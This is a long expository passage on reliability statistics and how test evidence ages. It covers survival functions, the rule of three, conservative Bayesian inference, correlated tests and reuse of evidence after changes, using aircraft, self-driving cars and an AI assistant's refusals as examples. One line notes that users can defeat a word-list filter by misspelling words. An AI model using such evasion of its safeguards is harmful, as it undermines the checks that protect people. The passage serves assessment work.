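The published algorithm stores its results differently but gives the same answer. It tracks the probability of the whole series of detector reports if the object were still there, and the overall probability of the series, allowing for every gap in which the object might have vanished. The belief at time t is the first probability times S(t), divided by the second. The computation per observation stays constant as the record grows, and the algorithm works with any survival function. For example, the change rate for an office that closes overnight can be zero until morning.

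Rosen and colleagues compared the filter with a simple rule that treats the latest detector report as certain. In their simulations, objects lasted up to 1,000 time units and the robot returned every 50 on average. The filter made better decisions about which objects to remove from the map, even with a general-purpose survival function. However, the simple rule had a lower average error than that version of the filter when the detector was accurate and visits were rare. The filter's estimated probability that an object was still there fell between visits, but most objects stayed where they were, so treating the last report as certain was usually closer to the truth. These results come from simulated objects that never returned after vanishing.

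*Perpetua* (2025) criticises the persistence filter for treating an object that disappears, such as a chair, as gone for good, though someone may bring it back. The two-state formula is a better prediction step for a claim about an assistant that its company might repair. Robot maps have also used a two-state model to estimate whether each patch of floor is occupied or free.

### When nobody knows the change rate

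All these calculations need a value for λ, and assessors often have only a vague idea of it. They can treat λ as uncertain and average the survival function over its possible values. One convenient choice is a gamma prior with shape 1 and inverse scale b, a length of time, which has the density b·exp(−bλ). Averaging gives

S(t) = ∫ b·exp(−bλ)·exp(−λt) dλ = b/(b + t)

with the integral running over all positive values of λ. If b is one year, the chance that the state lasts a year is 1/2, and the chance that it lasts two years is 1/3. Suppose somebody checks after the first year and finds that the state has lasted. The chance that it lasts another year is then (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. After two confirmed years it is 3/4, and after three it is 4/5.

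The check makes this difference only because λ is unknown. If λ were known to be 0.69 a year, the one-year survival chance would also be 1/2, but it would stay 1/2 after any number of successful years. When λ is unknown, each confirmed year makes high values of λ less plausible, which raises the chance of surviving the next year.

This calculation also appears in economics and biology. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) applied it to future rewards that might never arrive. A lender who knows the default rate should discount a repayment exponentially with delay. If the lender is unsure of the rate, and the uncertainty has the same exponential form, they should value the repayment in proportion to 1/(1 + kt), which is the formula above with k = 1/b.

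Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, uses similar mathematics to explain why things that have lasted a long time often last longer still. Ord shows that this can happen even when each thing has a constant hazard rate, and so doesn't grow stronger with age, provided that the observer doesn't know the rate. An atom of an unfamiliar isotope is exactly as likely to decay tomorrow as it was yesterday, but each day without a decay gives the observer reason to expect a longer life for it. Similarly, three good annual test results can justify more trust in an assistant without having made it any safer.

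Ord shows that if λ is certain to be above some minimum, survival eventually stops raising the expected remaining life. Commercial AI products seem likely to have such a minimum, because companies eventually replace all of them. The effect also disappears if the rate rises exponentially with age, as human mortality does in later life.

Survival counts as evidence only if somebody has confirmed it. If the team tested the assistant once and nobody has checked it since, the chance that it has survived two years is 1/3. If it had passed a check after the first year, its chance of surviving the second would be 2/3. The fact that the assistant is still on sale doesn't confirm that it still refuses harmful requests. If faults can come and go, even a second pass shows only that the assistant was good on two dates, so estimating λ requires either records of what happened between checks or checks that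 are frequent compared with how long a fault usually lasts.

HiPer, the robot-mapping system in *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026), applies this principle to individual objects. It first estimates how long an object will stay in place from the lifetimes of similar-looking objects in its training data, then adjusts that estimate each time the robot sees or misses the object. Two similar-looking mugs start with the same estimate, which rises for the one that stays put and falls for the one that somebody keeps moving. If the robot can't see a mug's place on a visit, the estimate for that mug doesn't change.

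Canh and colleagues tested HiPer on 120 simulated sequences of visits, using a score that penalizes confident mistakes most and in which lower is better. A map that never discounts old observations scored 2.470, the persistence filter with a single rate for all objects scored 0.341, and HiPer scored 0.265. These scores exaggerate the importance of the passage of time, because most of the first map's penalty came from treating old observations as certain. When every method's overconfidence was corrected using past results, that map gave every object the average chance of staying, and the scores became 0.344, 0.318 and 0.260. A single change rate, along with the detector reports, therefore added rather little to knowing the average, while knowing which kinds of objects tend to move added more.

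Change rates learned in one place can also fail in another. HiPer predicted that objects would stay in place for weeks, but in a small set of real robot recordings, people had rearranged objects between nearly every pair of visits, and HiPer scored 1.528. The filter with one rate did better than HiPer even after Canh and colleagues retuned all the methods on similar rooms. An assessor who uses a change rate from a different company's assistant runs the same risk.

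### Does age itself matter?

Some people object to the whole approach because time itself doesn't cause anything. A model stored on a disk does not get worse with age, and a live assistant can change an hour after its test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that age is not an effect size and that a number of days does not justify any general penalty. It suggests asking which part of a conclusion depends on the tested system being close to the current one. An old result is still evidence about the system that was tested.

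Time itself doesn't change a system, but elapsed time is usually defended as a stand-in for events that nobody saw. Suppose a company updates its assistant 20 times a year and each update has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling its refusals. The chance that the refusals survive the year's updates is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, which is close to exp(−0.4). A customer who can't see the updates can therefore estimate the chance after t years as exp(−λt), with λ = 0.4 per year. A customer who knows the number of updates should use that instead, because the date of the test then adds nothing. Two updates would give 0.96, and 60 would give 0.30.

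Changes can occur at a constant rate even if each has its own cause. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) found that among even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and cattle, a species' chance of extinction did not depend on how long it had existed. Its surroundings could still affect whether it died out.

Counting events works only if the count is complete. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) studied one company's deployment of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks through a series of actions, and found that performance also changed when no release was recorded. A list of releases was therefore not enough to show that earlier results still held. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) explains that such changes can happen when an agent's memory fills up with outdated assumptions or an outside tool starts returning different output without notice.

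Some changes happen without any outside event. *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning with Endogenous Change* (Hanks, Madigan and Gavrin, 2013) models medical patients, whose condition can change through processes inside the body as well as through outside influences. A doctor with a complete list of a patient's treatments and accidents would still need to know how long ago the last examination was. An assistant that saves notes from its conversations is similar, although the number of conversations since its last test may be a better measure than the number of days.

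It is sensible to model known causes directly and keep a smaller λ for the rest. If a customer knows of two updates and thinks unrecorded changes spoil the refusals at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that the refusals last the year is 0.98² × exp(−0.1), or about 0.87. Keeping λ at 0.4 and also making a deduction for each update would count the updates twice, because the 0.4 already includes them. Dean and Kanazawa noticed this double counting in their own program, which applied a general decay rate to waiting trucks and also predicted particular events, such as the store closing, that would make them leave.

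They also suggest how to find causes that are missing from the list. If many facts of one kind end at the same age or hour, the survival curve drops abruptly, and an event probably caused the drop. The foreman in their example might notice that trucks leave after the announcement that the factory closes in 15 minutes, and that drivers wait longer when there are free doughnuts. Adding the announcement to the program leaves less of the pattern to be explained by the passage of time.

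*R-BED* (2026), a framework for keeping track of evidence about AI systems, gives each record a review date, an expiry date if needed, and a list of changes that would make the evidence invalid sooner. For a stored copy of a model that nobody can edit, whether the evidence still counts would depend mainly on the list. A customer who can't see what the company changes can't list much, and has to rely mainly on the date.

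## What a record without failures says about the future

Suppose the company has kept the same model, instructions and filter since January, and people still send the same kinds of request. The January result is then as informative as it was in January, but it still rests on only 1,000 conversations. An assistant that gives in to one harmful request in 5,000 would pass such a test about four times out of five.

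A failure-free record is a run of tests or uses in which nobody saw the failure of interest. Assessors of safety-critical software usually require one before approving a system, so engineers have worked out fairly precisely how much it proves.

### The rule of three

If the assistant fails on each request with probability p, independently of the other requests, its chance of handling n requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To put an upper limit on p, the team rules out failure rates that would make a clean record unlikely, which by convention means a probability below 5 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of a clean record is just above 5 per cent after 298 tests and just below it after 299. So 299 clean tests give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

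Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The January team's 1,000 clean conversations give a limit of three failures per 1,000 harmful requests. To halve the limit, the team would have to double the number of tests.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 per cent means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. It is not the probability that this system is below the limit. For example, if 95 per cent of the assistants on the market fail in 0.3 per cent of conversations and the rest never fail, about one in 20 of the flawed ones will pass a test of 1,000 conversations, so nearly half of all the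 assistants that pass will be flawed.

The limit also holds only for operating conditions like those of the test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

### The next thousand requests

A hospital that uses the assistant may care less about the failure rate p than about whether anything will go wrong this year. If the team knew p, the chance that the next m requests all went well would be (1 − p)^m. Since the team doesn't know p, it has to average this chance over the possible values of p, weighted by how plausible each is after the test.

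The traditional choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. The chance of m more successes after n successes is then

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 1,000 clean conversations, the next one will go well with probability 99.9 per cent and the next 100 with probability 91 per cent. For the next 1,000 the chance is only 50 per cent, and for the next 10,000 it is 9 per cent. On this prior, a clean record gives about even odds of another clean run of the same length, and anyone who wants 99 per cent confidence needs a record about 99 times as long as the period ahead.

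Those figures depend on a uniform prior, which is a strange belief to hold before the test. It makes the assistant as likely to fail more than half the time as less than half the time, and gives it only one chance in 10,000 of having a failure rate below one in 10,000. The prior's smooth shape can still make the result too optimistic, even though the prior looks very pessimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that. They let the shape within each range vary. With the full uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean tests to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 uses will succeed. In the worst case that fits the three probabilities, the assessor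 needs 46,861. Assuming the full uniform shape therefore lowers the requirement by some 42,000 tests, without any evidence for that shape.

### Where testing alone gives out

A limit of 0.3 per cent may be good enough for an assistant that recommends recipes. Civil aircraft must meet a much stricter standard, often stated as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this demand is not absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

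*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Engineers testing ten copies continuously would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

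Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input had fallen from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

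Littlewood and Strigini explain that a program's reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. In one system they studied, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate extremely high reliability in complex software, even by combining test results with other evidence.

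Systems that people use rarely and engineers can test quickly are an exception. According to Butler and Finelli, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 16 days of testing. They thought few real-time systems would qualify. An AI assistant might do better, since a company can run thousands of test conversations at once, but somebody still has to decide whether each reply was acceptable.

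Self-driving cars raise the same problem. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Zhao and colleagues report that RAND put the distance needed to show a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers at about 5 billion miles, because some deaths would occur along the way.

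Waymo, the largest American operator of self-driving cars, had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. Fleets have grown since then, but *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the safety of machine-learning components, still calls it impractical to show from mileage alone that catastrophic events are rare. A company also updates its software as the miles accumulate, so the version now on the road may have driven few of those miles.

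### Starting from a belief someone can defend

Engineers usually know something about a system besides its test results. Bayesian methods can use that knowledge, but they normally require a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates. Few assessors could justify all of that. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on parts of the prior that the assessor chose for convenience.

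Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the main belief about the unknown failure rate X is

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ

where ε is the failure rate that the developers aimed for and θ is the assessor's confidence, before the test, that they achieved it. Infinitely many priors fit this belief. The method searches all of them for the one that leaves the assessor least confident, after the test, that X is below some required limit b.

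For a clean record, the worst prior allows just two failure rates. It puts probability θ on ε, the worst rate that still meets the developers' goal, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above b, the best one that still violates the claim. This makes good and bad systems as hard to tell apart by testing as the assessor's belief permits. After n clean tests, the lowest confidence that fits the belief is therefore

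θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Zhao and colleagues applied this conservative method to the claim that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe. RAND's classical estimate is 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. So the conservative method can require less driving than the classical one, as long as the assessor has good reasons for the initial confidence.

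The January team's simplified calculation, with two possible assistants, uses this worst prior. Anyone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the assistant never gives in, and assumes nothing else about its failure rate, can be at least 88 per cent confident after the test that the rate is no higher than one in 500.

The hard part is justifying θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved sound. They also point out that many self-driving cars have a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods even if they can't verify the neural networks. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions theoretical limits on how often a trained network errs on new data as another possible basis for θ. An assistant's developers would struggle to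 justify a belief about harmful requests as strongly.

With this method, an assessor who believes only that X is probably below ε can never become confident of a stricter limit, however many tests the system passes, because that belief allows every good system to have a failure rate of exactly ε. The worst prior also changes with the question. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one question to answer another will get an overly optimistic result while believing it to be cautious.

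### The chance that there is no fault at all

Software doesn't wear out. If a program contains no fault that could cause a certain kind of failure, it will never fail in that way, however long people use it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build a theory of aircraft certification on this fact. They write the chance of getting through n uses without a failure as

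P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^n

where P₀ is the probability that the software has no relevant fault, and q is the probability of failure on each use if it has one. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but P₀ stays the same, so it sets a floor under the prediction.

This makes a large difference over long periods. After its test, the January team is 88 per cent confident that the assistant never gives in, and otherwise expects a failure rate of one in 500. It should therefore put the probability that the next 1,000 requests all go well at 90 per cent, and the probability for the next million at 88 per cent. With a uniform prior, the same record gives 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent. A uniform prior gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero, so it implies that the assistant is certain to fail eventually.

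American and European regulators expect an aircraft type to have no catastrophic failure in the life of its fleet, which may mean 100 million to a billion flights. The type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Rushby and colleagues argue that the rest of the confidence has to come from examining the software and how it was developed. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and on this theory, meeting them raises P₀.

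This argument probably does not extend to language models. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, say that the software of self-driving cars cannot be expected to be free of faults because it relies on imperfect machine learning. An assistant relies on machine learning even more. If the best assistant the team can hope for gives in once in a million requests, the floor barely drops over the next 1,000 requests but is close to zero by the ten-millionth. The argument may still apply to narrower claims. For example, a filter meant to block every message containing a word on a fixed list could well do so without fault, though users can get round it by misspelling the word.

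### Using each stage to justify the next

Even a high P₀ may not satisfy a regulator, who will also want some protection in case the software does have a fault. Rushby and colleagues point out that on the first day the regulator needs enough confidence only for, say, the first six months, when few aircraft of the new type will be flying, rather than for the whole life of the fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record can support a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet.

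The calculation needs only P₀, the number of clean uses so far and the number of uses to come, because it assumes the worst possible value of q. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the software has no relevant fault. After 1,000 clean uses, there is at least a 97 per cent chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. If they are, the record is 2,000 uses long, and the same minimum applies to the next 2,000 and, if those are clean, to the 4,000 after them. For 10,000 further uses straight after the first 1,000, the minimum is only 93 per cent. For a given P₀, the minimum depends on how long the next stage is compared with the record so far.

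These percentages don't multiply into a guarantee for the whole series, whose worst-case probability is close to 90 per cent. Going in stages gives any fault a good chance of showing up while few people are exposed to it. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini developed the idea for self-driving cars in 2022. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how the method sets a "confidence horizon", a limited future period for which past safe operation supports a conservative prediction, and ties the size of each stage to it.

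Rushby and colleagues offered their account as a hypothesis about why aircraft certification works, and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible. Applying it to an assistant would bring further difficulties. When a company releases the assistant to 1,000 volunteers and then to the public, the mix of requests changes as well as their number. Volunteers may also fail to report a harmful answer they were happy to receive, so a stage without reported failures is weaker evidence than 1,000 conversations that somebody has read. Studying self-driving cars, Salako and Muhammad found that when records show that a failure occurred but not which kind, even an assessor who tries to allow for the missing detail can be too optimistic.

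### When the tests resemble one another

All the formulas so far treat tests as independent, with each giving the assistant a separate chance to fail. Suppose the January team wrote 50 requests and made 20 slightly different versions of each. If the assistant always treats the versions of a request alike, the team has in effect run only 50 tests, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

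An assessor often can't tell how similar the tests are. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, therefore treat independence as an assumption the assessor can be more or less confident in. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure (unrelated to the change rate). If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is greater than x, failures and successes both come in clusters. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test, with probability 1 − x, or fails every test. A system with a failure rate of one in 500 then has a 99.8 per cent chance of a clean record, whether the team runs ten tests or a million.

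The effect on conservative confidence is large. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor starts 75 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The table applies their worst-case result to that example. The third column adds a 5 per cent prior probability that failures cluster, and the last column also replaces "at most once in 100,000 uses" with "never".

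| Clean tests | Tests certainly independent | Tests may be correlated | Correlated, but the system may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% | 94% |

In the third column, confidence peaks at about 35,000 clean tests and then collapses. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses should have failed about five times in half a million tests. A clean record of that length is very unlikely for such a system, so the assessor has to consider that the tests may be flawed. They may all be too easy, or the scoring method may be unable to recognise a failure. Salako and Zhao prove that conservative confidence eventually falls to zero in their model, however small the initial suspicion of clustering, if the assessor gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero.

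If the system may be fault-free, more clean tests can't lower confidence, because a fault-free system would produce a clean record of any length. But confidence stops rising at about 94 per cent in this example, because useless tests would produce the same record. If the assessor can rule out clustering altogether, confidence approaches certainty, as in the second column.

A few failures can also help. One failure followed by thousands of passes rules out the most worrying explanation, that the system must either pass every test or fail every test. It also shows that the scoring method can detect a failure. Salako and Zhao found that confidence can then grow towards certainty with further clean tests, provided that the assessor only weakly suspected clustering to begin with, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required. The January team could get part of this benefit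 without waiting for a real failure by mixing some transcripts of harmful answers in with the others and checking that the scorers catch them.

Salako and Zhao argue that an assessor who can't rule out the worst case has no right to ignore it, in reply to the objection that hardly any real system passes everything or fails everything. They also cite a 1996 finding by Chen and Mills that a modest correlation between tests gives limits close to those for independent tests. The collapse in the table is therefore best read as a reason to check the tests before running many more of the same kind. The model assumes that the failure rate stays constant, so it can't represent an update that adds or removes a fault.

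## Carrying evidence over a change of conditions or version

The arithmetic of failure-free records assumes that the system and its operating conditions stay the same, but people often know that one of them has changed. The company may have opened the assistant to schools in April, or put a new model behind it in May. The person asking in July then has to decide how much of the January result to keep. Two failures that official inquiries examined in detail show the danger of keeping all of it.

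### Ariane 5 and the Patriot at Dhahran

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The fault was in its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the error arose in a part of the software that aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off to allow a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

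The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory the value stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup ran the same software and had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened.

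Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected, reasoning that each had a physical limit or a large margin of safety. But nobody had checked this against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test of the unit included it. The project had planned to include real units in its full flight simulations but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, simulations with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

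The Inquiry Board accepted that the project had technically valid reasons for leaving out the real units, but saw a definite risk in assuming that their use on Ariane 4 had validated them. In *Ariane 501* (1996), its summary of the inquiry, the European Space Agency promised to simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

The second failure involved a machine already in service. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

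According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count for use in calculations. The error grew in proportion to the battery's running time, from 0.0034 seconds after an hour to 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. Because the radar used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, a small timing error caused a large error in the predicted position.

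| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot's designers had expected a battery to stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection. After about 20 hours of continuous running, the target fell outside the area the radar was searching, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, but each installation required shutting the battery down for at least an hour or two, so the software can't have changed during that run.

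Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown the radar's search area shifting by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Army wrote a correction, but officials assumed that other users didn't run their systems for that long. They did not work out when the error would become disabling, and warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

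The Ariane 4 flights were good evidence about Ariane 4's trajectory, and short runs of a Patriot battery were good evidence about short runs. In each case, the people relying on that evidence had not tracked the condition that mattered. For the assistant, that condition might be the length of a conversation, if the January testers stopped after a few messages and some users in July go on for hours.

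### Recalculating for a new mix of inputs

When the change is only in how often each kind of input occurs, an assessor can recalculate the old result. The method is to sort the inputs into types, take the failure rate on each type from the old test, and weight it by the type's new frequency:

new failure rate = Σ (new frequency of type × failure rate on that type)

Suppose 90 per cent of requests in January were easy and 10 per cent were hard, and the assistant failed on 1 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate was 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9 per cent. If 60 per cent of requests in July are easy and 40 per cent are hard, and the assistant is as good at each kind as before, its overall failure rate rises to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20%, or 8.6 per cent, about three times the January rate.

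The uncertainty also increases. If the January test had 1,000 requests in that mix, only 100 were hard, and a 20 per cent rate measured on 100 requests has a standard error of 4 percentage points. That error has a weight of one tenth in January's overall rate and four tenths in July's, so the standard error of the overall rate rises from about 0.5 to about 1.6 points. An old test provides the least information about inputs that used to be rare, and a change of users can make those inputs common.

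A failure-free record has the same weakness. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 clean January conversations were in Polish. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the overall failure rate, but 20 clean tests only rule out a failure rate above about 14 per cent in Polish. If schools in Poland start using the assistant and 30 per cent of harmful requests are then in Polish, failures on those requests alone could amount to 4 per cent of all harmful requests and still be consistent with the January result.

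This method requires test results for every type of request. If the assessor knows nothing about the failure rate on one type, the only safe assumption is that the system always fails on it. If the July mix is 59 per cent easy requests, 39 per cent hard ones and 2 per cent of an untested type, the overall failure rate is between 8.4 and 10.4 per cent, depending on whether the assistant never fails on the untested type or always does. That range may be narrow enough to be useful. But if 30 per cent of requests are of an untested type, the range is 30 points wide and the assessor needs a new test.

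The failure rate within each type must also stay the same, which is harder to check because it depends on how someone defined the types. "The first 40 seconds of flight" would have been a single type for both rockets, with a failure rate of zero on Ariane 4. An assessor who split it by horizontal velocity would have seen that Ariane 5 belonged to a type with no tests. Similarly, "incoming Scud" would have needed splitting by hours since the battery's last restart. Narrower types are more likely to have stable failure rates, but each contains fewer tests.

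Reweighting can't help when the system itself has changed, because a new version can have a different failure rate on every type.

### Claims that a change made nothing worse

Engineers who replace a system usually believe the new one is at least as good, and several industries allow them to rely on this. In the United States, a company can get simplified approval for a medical device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, accepts proven-in-use arguments based on a component's operating record. The decision to treat Ariane's inertial unit as qualified rested partly on an argument of this kind.

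To use such a belief in a calculation, we need to know how strong it is. Let X_A be the unknown failure rate of the old system, or of the same system in its old conditions, and X_B the unknown failure rate of the new one. The "no worse than the existing system" constraint is

Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ

where φ is the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm. If φ is 1, every clean test of the old system counts as a clean test of the new one. Anything less gives the old record partial credit, and conservative Bayesian inference can work out how much from the least favourable prior.

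This φ depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a new version of the assistant fails on 0.2 per cent of easy requests and 25 per cent of hard ones. With January's mix it fails 2.7 per cent of the time, against 2.9 per cent for the old version. With July's mix it fails 10.1 per cent of the time, against 8.6 per cent for the old version. A developer who compared the versions on January's mix would correctly find the new one better for that mix, but July's users would see more failures than with the old version.

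In the short preprint *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao apply the constraint to a self-driving car that stays in one city as winter turns to summer. The car stays the same while the weather, light and traffic change. In their constructed example, an assessor wants to claim that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. For each season, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving, against 14 per cent in winter.

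They report that with 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9 per cent. They estimate that the 1,000 old winter scenarios are worth about 120 new summer ones.

The proof is omitted from the preprint, and the confidence figures look too high for the assumptions it states. The following prior satisfies all of them:

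| Prior probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | never fails | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | the same as in winter |
| 10% | always fails | 1 in 10,000 |

With this prior, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of 82.7 per cent after 200 clean summer scenarios and 84.7 per cent after adding the 1,000 winter ones. The true minimum can't be higher than 84.7 per cent, so the old record adds about 2 percentage points instead of 5.5. On these figures, the old record is worth about 160 new scenarios, the same order of magnitude as the preprint's 120.

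Lengthening the clean winter record eventually lowers confidence. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the same prior gives a confidence of only 75.5 per cent, lower than with no winter record. As with tests that may be correlated, such a long clean record is evidence against the good but imperfect car in the first row, and shifts belief towards the second row, in which winter is perfectly safe and summer is not.

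Zhao and colleagues had already found this effect in their work on self-driving cars. They asked how far a car with a clean record must drive in a new city, or after a major software update, before an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The first city required 69 million miles without a death, if the assessor began with strong confidence in the design. The requirement for the second depends heavily on φ:

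| Confidence that the change did no harm (φ) | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt therefore adds 19 million miles to the required driving. With 20 points of doubt, the new city requires more driving than the first one did, even though the car has a clean record from the first. This is because the assessor had strong evidence about the design in the first city, while the calculation for the second uses only the weaker belief that the design is probably no worse there. Zhao and colleagues advise against discarding the old record, though they think comparing the results with and without it is informative.

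### Replacing a system with a better one

A developer may have some reason to believe that the new version is better, for example because engineers fixed known bugs. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied how much such a belief supports a claim of reliability, with and without new tests. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that its replacement is no worse. If nobody tests the replacement, the worst-case expected failure rate is 11 per cent, because the assessor hasn't ruled out an update so bad that the system fails on every demand.

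A little testing removes most of that risk. The worst-case expected failure rate falls to about 0.5 per cent after ten tests without a failure, and to about 0.1 per cent after 1,000. It then stops falling, because a failure rate of exactly 0.1 per cent for both systems is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. To justify a lower figure, the assessor needs a reason to think that the old system may have had a failure rate far below 0.1 per cent, or no faults at all.

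This result is useful to anyone who must decide what to do on the day of an update. A short test can reveal a severe problem, but it takes a long test to show that the new version is as good as a very reliable predecessor.

Suppose an assessor is certain that the new version is better, uses the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new system, and updates it with new tests. Littlewood and colleagues also found that this method is optimistic, although it seems cautious because the new system can only be better than the prior suggests.

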